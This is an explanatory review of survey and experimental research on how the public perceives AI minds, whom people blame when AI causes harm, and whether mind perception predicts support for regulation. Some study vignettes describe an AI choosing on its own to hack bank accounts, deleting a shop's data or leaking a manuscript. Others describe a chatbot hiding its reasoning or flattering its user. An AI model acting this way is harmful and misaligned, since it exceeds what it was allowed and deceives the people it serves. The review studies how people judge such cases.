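How people think of AI is also associated with how they treat it. YouGov found that 35% of respondents always or often said things like "please" and "thank you" to AI assistants, compared with 55% of those who saw AI as a personal assistant. Younger adults and frequent users were also more polite, so seeing AI as an assistant may not be the cause.

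## Why did belief in AI feelings rise and then fall back?

No study has settled why Americans rated AI as more emotional in 2023 than in 2021, or why the ratings had returned to their earlier level by 2026. The change was small, about 3 points on a 100-point scale, and the share of people who said that some AI is sentient barely moved. Five explanations are plausible. They make different predictions about agency and experience, though their supporters have seldom stated those predictions.

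| Explanation | Agency | Experience | Data that could single it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact with chatbots makes people see more mind in AI | Rises | Rises, but less | Ratings by the same people before and after they first try a chatbot |
| Regular use makes a chatbot seem like a tool | Steady, or up as people find uses for it | Falls | Several years of ratings by the same people, in which only users' ratings fall |
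| Chatbots' own statements about feelings influence users | Little change | Goes up with claims of feeling, down with denials | Users' ratings before and after a company changes how its chatbot answers such questions |
| People who feel threatened deny that AI has a mind | Steady, because capable machines are the threat | Falls | An experiment that makes people feel threatened, then asks them to rate AI |
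| The respondents changed, or the meaning of "AI" did | Moves together with experience | Moves together with agency | Yearly ratings of one named machine by the same people |

The AIMS index for late 2024 suggests that agency ratings also fell back. If so, an explanation that covers only belief in AI feelings is incomplete.

### First contact

Psychologists Oliver Jacobs, Farid Pazhoohi and Alan Kingstone have tested whether contact with a chatbot makes people see more mind in it. *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (QOSHE, 2026), written by one of them, describes their latest work, four experiments with models including ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude. Some participants read short examples of chatbot replies, while others chatted with the models live. Even a brief demonstration raised ratings of agency and, in some cases, of experience. The article doesn't give the size of these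 increases, so they may have been larger or smaller than the 3-point change in the national average.

Reading examples sometimes had more effect than a live conversation. The researchers think this is because people who could ask the chatbot anything often asked plain factual questions, as they would with a search engine. Selected examples can also show humour, creativity and unusual reasoning.

Exposure to selected examples could help explain both the rise and the fall. In early 2023, many people knew ChatGPT mainly from poems and jokes that others had chosen to share. Anyone who later used it to convert a recipe would have seen duller output. But this is speculation, and in late 2024 most AIMS respondents still said they had never had a conversation with an AI.

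Some people are also more likely than others to see feelings in a chatbot. In *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, a 2025 thesis covering eleven experiments, Jacobs found that lonelier people attributed more capacity for experience to language models, but not more agency. The strength of this link depended on how much previous contact people had with such models.

### Familiarity

One-time surveys find that frequent users see chatbots as less like tools. In Colombatto and Fleming's survey, frequent users of ChatGPT attributed more consciousness to it. Colombatto said in the University of Waterloo's announcement that "a conversation alone can lead us to think" that such a system has a mind. But daily use might make a chatbot seem more like a tool, because people see it repeat stock phrases and ignore instructions.

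The pattern is similar among teenagers. *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents* (Pan, Xu and Ward, 2025) surveyed 487 people aged 13 to 19, who on average rated AI at 4.6 out of 10 for agency and 2.7 for experience. Heavier users gave higher ratings for both, with correlations of 0.19 for agency and 0.26 for experience. But the survey counted unlocking a phone with one's face as AI use, and that is unlikely to lead people to believe AI has feelings.

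These surveys cannot show how using chatbots affects people's beliefs. Suppose 100 people try a chatbot, and half think it feels a little while half think it feels nothing. If nobody changes their mind but most of the second group get bored and stop, the remaining users will attribute more feeling to it than the people who quit. Pan and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether the use or the belief came first.

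Researchers can avoid part of the problem by following the same people over time. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, recruited 110 Americans who already used Replika or Character.AI, two AI companion apps. Participants chatted with a plain new chatbot once a week for four weeks, and 84 stayed to the end. After the first chat, they rated the new bot's agency, or what it could do, 0.15 points lower than their own companion's on a 7-point scale. The gap grew to 0.55 points in the second week and shrank to 0.27 by the fourth. For experience, or what the bot could feel, the gap was 0.77 points at the start and 0.90 at the end, with no significant pattern over time.

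In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. On the first day, before anyone knew their assignment, participants reported how much they wanted company. In the Replika group, those who wanted company more tended to anthropomorphize the chatbot more (a correlation of 0.40). The link was about as strong on day 21 (0.38) as on day 7 (0.34). If people who want company also use chatbots more, a one-time survey would find a link between use and anthropomorphism even if use had no effect.

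Guingrich and Graziano measured loneliness separately and found that it did not predict anthropomorphism (0.03). This seems to conflict with Jacobs's result, but their single anthropomorphism score combined experience with agency, consciousness and human likeness, which could hide a link between loneliness and experience alone.

In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026), Ho, Hu and colleagues had 52 students in Singapore chat with ChatGPT as a friend for five days and keep a journal for another five. The students rated AI a third of a standard deviation more lifelike after the chats than after the journal, but not significantly more human-like.

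In the largest of these trials, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Their sense that the model understood them fell by about 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale. Of all the studies, this one comes closest to supporting the familiarity explanation, and the decline resembles the drop in social connection in the AIMS survey. However, a person can feel less understood by a chatbot without changing their mind about whether it has feelings.

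None of these studies lasted longer than about a month, so they could easily miss a change that takes years. Few studies have tested how repeated encounters with AI affect the mental states people attribute to it. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a plan for a study that its designers call the first such test, though that overlooks some of the work above.

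Familiarity would also need a very strong effect to move the national average, because only 29% of AIMS respondents in late 2024 said they had ever talked to a robot or AI. For these people alone to cause a 3-point drop, their average rating would have to fall by about 10 points.

### Chatbots' statements about themselves

The British trial mainly tested the effects of a chatbot's manner. Kirk and colleagues altered the model's internal calculations to create five versions, ranging from cold to warm. The warm versions' replies included jokes, displays of emotion, claims of lived experience and expressions of interest in the user, while the cold versions' replies were formal and distant.

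After four weeks, people who had talked to warm versions rated AI 11 points higher for seeming conscious than people who had talked to cold ones. They also scored 4.9 points higher on belief that AI really is conscious, although most participants still did not believe it. The belief score combined five items about being conscious, having emotions, being self-aware and feeling pleasure and pain, so it provides little evidence about belief in AI agency. Because the researchers measured these beliefs only at the end, they could not tell whether the warm versions had strengthened the beliefs or the cold ones had weakened them.

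Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the same questions a month later. The beliefs of those who talked to warm versions differed by only 0.9 points from the beliefs of those who talked to cold ones, which could easily be chance. Kirk and colleagues conclude that only repeated conversations change what people believe about AI in general. But a single conversation may have had an effect that wore off during the month, which would fit the immediate effects that Jacobs and his co-authors found.

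The trial could not separate claims of feeling from jokes and friendliness. A study by Kang and colleagues, summarised in *AI and Consciousness* (2026), looked at such features one by one. A small group of people in Korea read sample conversations and rated how likely the chatbot was to be conscious. They gave higher ratings when its replies reflected on its own thinking or expressed emotions, which *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) specifies were the system's own. They gave lower ratings when the replies displayed knowledge, so a chatbot that people use mainly for facts may seem less conscious.

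None of these experiments tested a plain denial, such as "I don't have feelings." A denial might lower ratings of experience, but it could also raise them, because the chatbot would appear to be reflecting on itself. It might barely change ratings of agency, because conversation suggests agency whatever is said. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* reviews research in which infants treated the ability to converse as a sign of agency. In one experiment, one-year-olds watched an actor talk to a furry box that beeped in reply.

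Descriptions of chatbots have had mixed effects on how people see them. In an experiment with 470 participants, Chen, Kim and colleagues found that people attributed more mental capacities to language models after watching videos that presented them as companions (*Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*). Stone (2025) found no such effect when 529 people read news stories that described the models in either human-like or computational terms (*Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*). Whichever version they read, participants rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, but below everything except robots for experience.

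Chatbots' statements probably do not explain the fall. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones behaved more like a friend, by almost one point a year on a 10-point scale. If users' beliefs had followed the chatbots' replies, ratings of AI feelings should have risen during those years. The effect of those replies may also be too small to see in a national survey. If 29% of adults had shifted by the full 4.9 points, the average would have moved by only 1.4 points.

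### Threat

AIMS researchers suspect that people see AI as a rival and are reacting against it. In the Sentience Institute's announcement, co-founder Jacy Reese Anthis calls AI "a new social entity", says that this is "deeply threatening", and argues that people are rethinking what it means to be human and to be sentient. Pauketat adds that people react against giving moral standing to sentient AIs "as if they were already here." On this view, people who see AI catching up with human abilities may insist that machines can't feel in order to protect the difference that remains.

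The threat explanation therefore predicts lower ratings of experience but not of agency. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* explains that people expect machines to calculate, plan and carry out tasks, so crediting a machine with agency doesn't blur the line between humans and machines. Crediting it with feelings does, because people consider feeling part of what defines a human.

There is some evidence that people redraw this line when they learn about AI. Psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin had about 800 people read an article about either advances in AI or the remarkable attributes of trees, and then rate how essential 20 traits are to being human, according to Stanford University's business school. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that people think AI lacks, such as personality, morality and relationships. They did not give lower ratings to traits that humans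 share with AI, such as logic and language, Santoro and Monin write in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

The researchers collected these data before ChatGPT became widely known, and they ask whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened. Their participants also rated human beings rather than AI, and a person can decide that feelings matter more to being human without thinking that AI has fewer of them.

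Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone found nearly the opposite in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024). The study had 133 participants, according to a summary by the developmental psychologist pilyoung. They answered questions about the human mind before and after reading examples of ChatGPT handling difficult questions. Afterwards, they considered agency and experience less unique to humans but rated themselves higher on both.

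The two findings can both be true, since a trait can be essential to humans without being unique to them. Although the higher self-ratings look defensive, people trying to protect what sets humans apart would be unlikely to concede that feeling is less unique to humans.

Belief in AI feelings may depend on what the AI can do. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, people saw a humanlike mind in AI with social and emotional skills, and then judged actual people to be less human. When the AI had abilities humans lack, they contrasted people with it instead. AI that far outperforms humans might therefore seem more alien, and less likely to feel anything.

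The timing does not fit the threat explanation well. In the AIMS survey, perceived threat rose between 2021 and 2023, while ratings of AI feelings were also rising. Pew's measure of concern then levelled off, while the ratings of feelings fell. Threat could still have caused the fall, but only with a delay or after some further change.

Threat is a better explanation for the decline in moral concern than a fall in perceived mind. Anthis and colleagues cite a review which found that people care more about an AI when they see more mind in it, so seeing less mind in today's chatbots could make people care less about them. But this would not explain why fewer people think that *sentient* AIs deserve respect, because that question is already about AIs that can feel.

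But people can turn against AI because they are tired of fake pictures, for example, without seeing it as a rival or worrying about human uniqueness. Anthis told Gault that much of the talk about AI had been negative, and mentioned data centres, job losses and "slop" (low-quality AI content).

Researchers could use the public AIMS data to check whether people who feel more threatened give lower ratings for AI feelings. The result would be hard to interpret, because seeing feelings in a machine can also unsettle people, as Gray and Wegner found when they described a computer that could feel hunger. An experiment that made people feel more threatened would be more informative. Even then, ratings of agency might fall along with ratings of experience, since Pauketat and colleagues found that people infer one from the other.

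### New respondents, or a new idea of "AI"

Each AIMS wave has new respondents, so the averages could have moved without anybody changing their mind. In late 2024, the Ipsos and Prolific samples differed by 5 points on the mind perception index, which is more than the whole rise or fall. Changes in how the panel companies recruit volunteers could therefore produce a 3-point rise and fall. Because the survey doesn't follow the same people over time, it also can't support the claim in the subheading of Gault's article that people dislike AI more the more they interact with it.

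Chance may also have played a part. The rise and the fall both depend on the 2023 wave, so both could have appeared if that sample happened to include a few too many people who see feelings in AI. Chance alone would produce a bump this large in the ratings for emotions and feelings perhaps once in 50 times, and the survey asked 86 questions, so there were many opportunities for one to appear. The 2023 rise in ratings of analytical thought is too large to dismiss as chance.

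Respondents may also have started picturing chatbots rather than AI in general. In 2023, large language models scored 9 points lower for analytical thought than "robots/AIs" did. If a third of respondents had made that switch by late 2024, the average score would have dropped by 3 points without anyone changing their opinion of either.

This explanation fits the fall better than familiarity or threat does, because it predicts that ratings of agency and experience would fall together, as they seem to have done. It doesn't explain the rise, because people had already started to associate AI with chatbots by the spring of 2023, which should have lowered the ratings then too. Perhaps people's first encounters with ChatGPT raised their ratings of AI in general, and the change in what they pictured as AI lowered the average later.

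The average could also return to its 2021 level while opinion became more divided, if one group's ratings rose and another's fell by as much. Anthis told Gault that a divide will grow between people who care for AI and people who flatly oppose it. The institute already has the data to check for such a split by calculating the spread of ratings in each wave. Finding out why individuals changed their minds would require surveying the same people every year, asking them to rate a named chatbot, and asking what they picture when they read "AI".

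## Whom do people hold responsible when an AI causes harm?

Many people put some of the blame on an AI when it causes harm, but few blame the AI alone. They usually also blame the company behind it, the person who used it, or both. The shares vary widely across studies, partly because researchers have used "responsible" to mean different things.

Suppose Ruth takes a blood thinner and asks a chatbot whether she can safely add a herbal supplement. The chatbot's answer is yes, but the combination is dangerous, and she ends up in hospital with internal bleeding.

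### Four kinds of responsibility

| Kind | The question in Ruth's case | What can count as an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | What led to the bleeding? | Anything that made a difference, including the supplement |
| Blame | Who did wrong? | Anyone or anything that people think should have acted better |
| Deserved punishment | Who should suffer for it? | Whoever people think deserves a penalty |
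| Legal liability | Who must pay for her treatment? | Only a person or an organisation |

The same people can judge an AI's role in causing harm differently from its blame for that harm. In one of five experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), a person ordered an AI to hack bank accounts, and it did. Participants rated the AI 62 out of 100 for causing the losses but 47 for blame. They rated the person 82 for cause and 87 for blame.

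Punishing a machine is hard to compare with punishing a person. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025), a review of research on punishing AI, describes a study of a self-driving car accident in which researchers asked whether the engineer should be "punished", the company "punished financially" and the car "destroyed". But someone who wants a faulty car destroyed may only think it is unsafe, and not want to punish it.

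Legal liability has stricter conditions. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught mock jurors three tests based on US negligence law. A party is at fault only if a careful party would have acted differently, doing so would probably have prevented the harm, and a reasonable observer could have foreseen that kind of harm. Ruth's lawyers would argue that a careful company would have tested its chatbot's answers about medicines, that she took the supplement because of the answer, and that bleeding was a foreseeable result. The company's lawyers might reply that a careful patient would have asked a pharmacist. US law does not treat an AI system as a legal person, so nobody can sue the chatbot, and jurors who blame it have to assign that blame to someone else or drop it.

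### Cars, robots and punishment before 2022

The best-known early experiments were about cars. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018; an early version of a 2020 article) described a car that hits and kills a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a backup driver who could take over, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The two sets of ratings hardly differed, so the researchers combined them.

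When only one driver made a mistake, that driver got most of the blame. In the first study, 786 people rated the driver at fault about 63 points higher for blame than the other driver on a 100-point scale, with no significant difference between human and machine drivers. When a human and a machine both failed to prevent the crash, people blamed the human more, by about 17 points in the first study and 13 in the second.

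The machine got less blame because a human was involved. A machine that failed to swerve as the main driver scored 68 when its backup was another machine but 57 when its backup was a human, though it did the same thing in both cases. The machine's score also included ratings of the company that made the car, so a careless human seems to have reduced the blame on the industry as a whole. In Ruth's case, the equivalent would be a juror who thinks the chatbot's answer was wrong but that she should have checked it.

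Other car experiments found the opposite. Nguyen and colleagues cite one by Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. So research on cars does not support a general rule that people blame machines less than humans.

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) compared a robot with a human and a company that did the same thing. The 513 US participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, each read one of 12 versions of a story in which "Jarvis" manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot able to make its own decisions. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and in whether people fell ill or heavy rain prevented any harm.

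Knowledge mattered most to participants, who judged all three kinds of Jarvis much more harshly for polluting knowingly. They agreed about as readily that the robot "knew" as that the human did, even when the next page offered weaker wording, such as that Jarvis "had information". So people were willing to say a robot had the guilty knowledge that blame normally requires, although the story had told them that it did.

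When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company. Oddly, they also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suspect that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible. The evidence is thin, because each version had only about 43 readers and the difference was barely significant when the robot knew (p = 0.047) and not significant when it did not (p = 0.078). The researchers also asked only about Jarvis, so they could not tell whether participants instead blamed the farming company that owned the fields.

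In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020) had 3,315 US participants each read about an AI program, a robot or a human that committed an offence in medicine or war. Participants rated the offender's responsibility, its awareness of what it had done and how much it deserved punishment, on scales from 0 to 3. A smaller study of 244 people, matched to the population, gave the same results.

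| Average rating (0–3) | AI programs and robots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Deserves punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Aware of its actions | 0.54 | 1.92 |

The same participants mostly doubted that punishing a machine would achieve much. On a scale from −2 to +2, they averaged −0.75 on whether punishment would deter the machine from future offences and −0.89 on whether it would serve as retribution. They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need in order to pay compensation.

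One explanation is that participants took "punishing" an AI to mean correcting it, since they tended to think that a machine could learn from its wrongdoing (+0.55). But those who thought so were no keener on punishment than anyone else, while those who thought punishment would deter the machine were keener (a correlation of 0.34). Anger may also explain some of the wish to punish. Ungless and colleagues describe an experiment in which people gave up part of their own reward to reduce the payout of a computer program that had cheated them, though they later recognised that money meant nothing to the program.

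Lima and colleagues also asked about the humans involved, such as the manufacturer and the supervisor, and participants thought that they, like the machine, deserved punishment.

### Chatbots and self-driving cars as moral agents

In a US survey, Ladak and colleagues asked participants to rate chatbots, cars, animals and people on the same scales from 0 to 100. The survey covered 26 entities, 14 of them AIs, and each participant rated 13. To measure moral agency, it asked how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how far the entity would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. To measure moral patiency, it asked how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern the entity deserves.

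| System | As a moral agent | As a moral patient |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Full Self-Driving car | 55, about level with a chimpanzee | Above the chatbots, below an ant |
| Replika (companion) and Wysa (mental health support) | Below a chimpanzee, above every other animal in the study | Below an ant |
| ChatGPT | About level with a cat | Below an ant |
| Roomba vacuum cleaner | 23, about level with a crab | 18, about level with a hard drive |

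An adult human scored 94 as a moral agent, and a corporation also scored far above every AI, even the car. The two chatbots that offer emotional support scored higher than ChatGPT, perhaps because people could imagine them doing more damage to someone in distress. Ladak and colleagues suggest that the severity of possible harm also explains the car's score. Cicero, the Diplomacy program, was rated highest of the AIs for planning and self-control but outscored only two of the others as a moral agent, perhaps because little is at stake in a board game.

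These scores don't show whom people would blame in Ruth's case. A high rating for the car could partly reflect blame meant for Tesla, because two short questions can't fully separate blame for a product from blame for its maker. Ladak and colleagues checked for this and thought it unlikely to explain their results.

### Dividing blame among user, company and chatbot

In most of Carro and Lagnado's scenarios, people blamed whoever chose the harmful act. The scenarios described money disappearing from hacked bank accounts, and participants from Britain and the United States rated separately how much they blamed a person and an AI.

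| What happened | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person tells AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| Person tells AI to make money, and AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells person to make money by hacking, and person does it | 87 | 57 |
| AI tells person to make money, and person chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

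In the fourth row, the AI proposed the crime but got less blame than the person who carried it out. This case is the closest of the five to bad advice, and the result suggests that people expect users to refuse. But the person in that story hurt other people and knew that hacking was wrong, whereas Ruth hurt only herself and believed the supplement was safe.

Another experiment added the AI's developer to the story. In one version, the developer had found in testing that the system could attack banks and released it anyway. In the other, it had skipped the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both. Compared with the earlier experiment, ratings of the AI barely changed, while ratings of the user fell, especially when the user had asked for something innocent. If Ruth's case worked the same way, learning that the company had never tested its chatbot on drug questions would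 lead people to blame Ruth less, but would do less to reduce their blame of the chatbot. However, the developer was plainly careless in both versions, and a careful one might have drawn much less blame.

Nguyen and colleagues used a stricter method, in which blaming one party more meant blaming the others less. In November 2026 they reported an experiment with 199 US volunteers from Prolific, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each volunteer read two of four stories about harm involving generative AI and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. The volunteers then learned that an AI cannot be legally at fault and divided the fault again among the other three.

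Only 36% gave the AI any fault in either story. They did so most often when an AI leaked an author's manuscript (40% of answers) or deleted a shop's data (37%), and least often in a story about a chatbot's diet plan (10%). That plan was safe and came with a warning to people with kidney disease. The victim had ignored the warning, and a friend's suggestion to fast caused the harm. With the AI excluded, participants gave the victim 64% of the fault on average. They would probably blame Ruth less, even though this story might seem closest to hers, because her chatbot gave a wrong answer with no warning.

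What happens to the AI's share affects how much money a victim receives. Imagine a juror who gives Ruth 30% of the fault, the company 50% and the chatbot 20%, and then has to reassign the chatbot's share. Many US states deduct the victim's share of the fault from the compensation. If Ruth's losses are $100,000, the outcome could be any of these:

| Where the chatbot's 20% goes | Ruth's fault | Company's fault | Ruth receives |
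|---|---|---|---|
| All to the company | 30% | 70% | $70,000 |
| To both, in proportion to their existing shares | 37.5% | 62.5% | $62,500 |
| Mostly to Ruth | 45% | 55% | $55,000 |

A few states bar any payment to a victim who is even slightly at fault, so Ruth would receive nothing there in any of the three cases.

Of the 97 answers in the experiment that had given the AI some fault, 71 moved at least part of it to the victim or the user instead of the company. A proportional split, as in the second row, would also give them some of the AI's share, and the victim or user ended up with clearly more than that in only 26 of the 95 answers where the comparison was possible. In two of the four stories, the company had not caused the harm, so there was good reason not to pass the AI's fault to it. Other participants gave all of the AI's fault to the company. One wrote, "If a machine cannot be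 held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

Smaller studies have asked people to explain whom they blame. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), interviewees found fault with the human in every scenario, often for not walking away or trying another AI, while some blamed the developer as the source of whatever the AI did. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, when a chatbot hid its reasoning, 13 participants held the model responsible, 11 the company and 2 the user. When the chatbot flattered its user, 6 blamed the user. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, participants distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company, a finer distinction than most surveys allow.

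Much less is known about how people assign blame when the user is a child or is in distress. Neither Carro and Lagnado nor Nguyen and colleagues included such a case. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of people who role-play with chatbots on the companion service Character.AI, found that users disagreed about who was responsible for what the chatbots produced. In a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, more respondents said that chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than said that chatbots help (Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). People who agree that chatbots do harm may still disagree about whether the company, the user or a parent should have prevented it.

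### Does seeing a mind in AI protect companies?

Some researchers expect people who see a mind in a chatbot to blame both the chatbot and the company that built it. Others worry that people will blame the chatbot instead of the company. The evidence fits the first view better, although few studies have tested the two directly.

Support for the first view comes mainly from studies of other harms. Joo (2024), cited by Carro and Lagnado, found that people who saw more mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human involved less accountable. Shank and DeSanti (2018), cited by Nguyen and colleagues, used stories based on real AI failures. When a story described a moral violation, readers judged the AI's conduct more wrong, but not that of its programmers, users or organisation.

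Nguyen and colleagues found hardly any link between how much of a mind people saw in AI and how much they blamed it. People who saw more agency in the AI systems they used every day blamed the fictional AIs only slightly more (a correlation of 0.12), and the result for experience was similar (0.11). Either result could be due to chance. The test was not ideal, because participants rated the minds of familiar products rather than those of the AIs in the stories. Two-thirds of them also gave zero on both questions about pain and pleasure, which left few people who thought AI could feel either to compare with the rest. The study could have missed a weak link but would probably have detected a strong one.

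Ladak and colleagues found a clearer link, but perceived agency and experience together accounted for only 11% of the variation in how far people saw AIs as moral agents. The two mattered about equally, although in the usual theory responsibility depends on agency alone.

Whether people think a party could and should have prevented the harm is a better guide to blame. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants both questions about the victims, users and companies in their stories. When comparing two parties that had unintentionally helped cause the harm, participants assigned at least as much fault to the one that met more of these conditions in 84% of cases. The figure would have been 58% if the shares of fault had been shuffled at random. By this reasoning, Ruth's view of the chatbot's mind would matter less than whether she thinks the company could easily have blocked the answer.

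The form of the question also affects which view seems right. If people must divide 100% of the fault, blaming the chatbot more means blaming someone else less, even if they are just as angry with the company as before. If they rate each party on a separate scale, they can blame everyone. Lima and colleagues used separate scales and found that people wanted to punish both machines and those behind them. A ranking shows the order of blame but not the amounts. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 815 people rank the user, the developer and the AI in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, and found that describing AI in human terms made no substantial difference to the rankings.

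Companies may gain more by blaming the user than by blaming the machine. In Awad and colleagues' experiments, people blamed the car and its maker less when a human shared in the mistake. Hans's study of juries, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals but were also suspicious of people who claimed to have been injured.

### How courts have treated such cases

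Air Canada's chatbot wrongly indicated that a passenger, Jake Moffatt, could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling to a relative's funeral. When Moffatt sued, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. Ungless and colleagues write that the airline was as responsible for the chatbot's accuracy as for the rest of its website. They describe its defence as an attempt at "agency laundering", in which an organisation uses an algorithm to distance itself from an outcome.

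The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page of its website. The tribunal saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. It was more generous to the user than many participants in the studies above, who often fault people for relying on an AI. Ruth could make a similar argument if a pharmacy had put the chatbot on its own website. But the ruling concerned a small sum and does not bind other courts, and a judge might expect more caution from someone making a medical decision.

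In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become emotionally dependent on one of the service's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to continue, including the claim that the app was a defective product. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle, so no jury decided how to divide the fault. The parents of another teenager, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his death, and the company has argued in court that he misused ChatGPT. Participants in experiments often blame the user as well.

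Lay people and courts agree that a company can be responsible for what its chatbot produces, but they differ over the chatbot itself. A third of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors thought the chatbot was partly at fault, while no court can order a chatbot to pay. In a case like Ruth's, the verdict form would list only the company and Ruth, so nobody could tell how much of Ruth's share of the blame jurors had first assigned to the chatbot.

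Some laws make the question of fault less important. Under a European Union directive that applies to products released from 9 December 2026, a person harmed by defective software, including AI, does not have to prove that the company was careless. If several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. No US state has a comparable rule for AI products, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

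### Has blame changed since 2022?

No known survey has asked the same question about blame before and after ChatGPT's release. Earlier experiments were mostly about cars, robots and military or medical systems, while later ones are mostly about chatbots and AI agents. The scales also differ, and many of the earlier participants came from Mechanical Turk, while most of the later ones came from Prolific. Comparing the averages would mix these differences with any real change in opinion.

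Studies from before and after 2022 have found that people tend to blame an AI less than a human for the same act. Stuart and Kneer found this in 2021 for a robot whose fertiliser made people ill. In 2026 Carro and Lagnado reported an average blame rating of 47 for an AI that obeyed an order to hack bank accounts and 87 for a human who obeyed the same order. This suggests some continuity, but blame for AI could have risen or fallen a good deal between the two studies while staying below blame for humans.

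A direct test would take little work, because Stuart and Kneer published their story and questions in full, and researchers could give them to a new American sample. They would also need a version in which Jarvis is a chatbot that recommends the fertiliser to a farmer, because a change in how people judge robots may not extend to a machine that only gives advice.

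## Do people who see more mind in AI want more oversight of it?

There is little evidence that people who see more mind in AI want more oversight of it. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 supplement to the AIMS survey, Americans who saw more mind in large language models felt less threatened by AI and were less supportive of bans on sentient AI and similar technologies. People who feel threatened by AI tend to want tighter rules, but seeing a mind in AI seems to explain little of why they feel threatened.

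### The supposed chain

Seeing more mind in AI might lead people to support stricter regulation by making AI seem more threatening or less trustworthy. For their experiments on the imaginary office assistant Corion, Pauketat and colleagues similarly predicted that describing an AI as autonomous or sentient would raise both perceived threat and support for regulation.

Seeing a mind in AI could lead someone to want more oversight of it or less. Suppose Priya's employer gives her an AI assistant that books meetings. If she decides it has goals of its own, she may worry about what it will do with access to her email, and want the government to test such products. But she could also conclude that an assistant with a mind understands people and is less likely to make a terrible mistake, and so trust it more and see less need for rules. Or she might think it can suffer, and want to ban such machines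 for their own sake. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a moratorium on artificial conscious experience in 2021, and Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, name his proposal as an inspiration for their survey questions about bans. So even a clear link between seeing a mind in AI and supporting bans would not show that people wanted the bans out of fear.

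Testing the full chain requires measuring mind perception, threat or trust, and support for regulation in the same people. The Corion experiments and the 2023 supplement both did this, but their results support different conclusions.

### Autonomy and perceived threat

In the four Corion experiments, 2,702 US adults from Prolific read a description of Corion and then a short story about a working day in which the boss blamed Corion for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues had stopped. Participants then answered questions about AI in general. Perceived harm was their average agreement with the three AIMS statements about threat, and support for bans was their average agreement with three other statements, such as "I support a global ban on the development of AI-enhanced humans."

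Experiment 1 varied only Corion's autonomy, and Experiment 2 only its sentience. Experiments 3 and 4 varied both, so each participant read about a Corion that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The table gives the size of each effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. Psychologists usually call a *d* of 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The values for Experiments 3 and 4 are calculated from the published test statistics.

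| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of autonomy on support for bans | Effect of sentience on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | +0.28 | +0.12 (not significant) | Not tested | Not tested |
| 2 | 256 | Not tested | Not tested | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | +0.24 | Not significant | Not significant | −0.15 |
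| 4 | 1,451 | +0.11 | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

Describing Corion as autonomous raised perceived harm every time it was tested. In Experiment 1, the increase was about half a point on a seven-point scale. Measured in standard deviations, the increase in Experiment 4, by far the largest experiment, was less than half that in Experiment 1.

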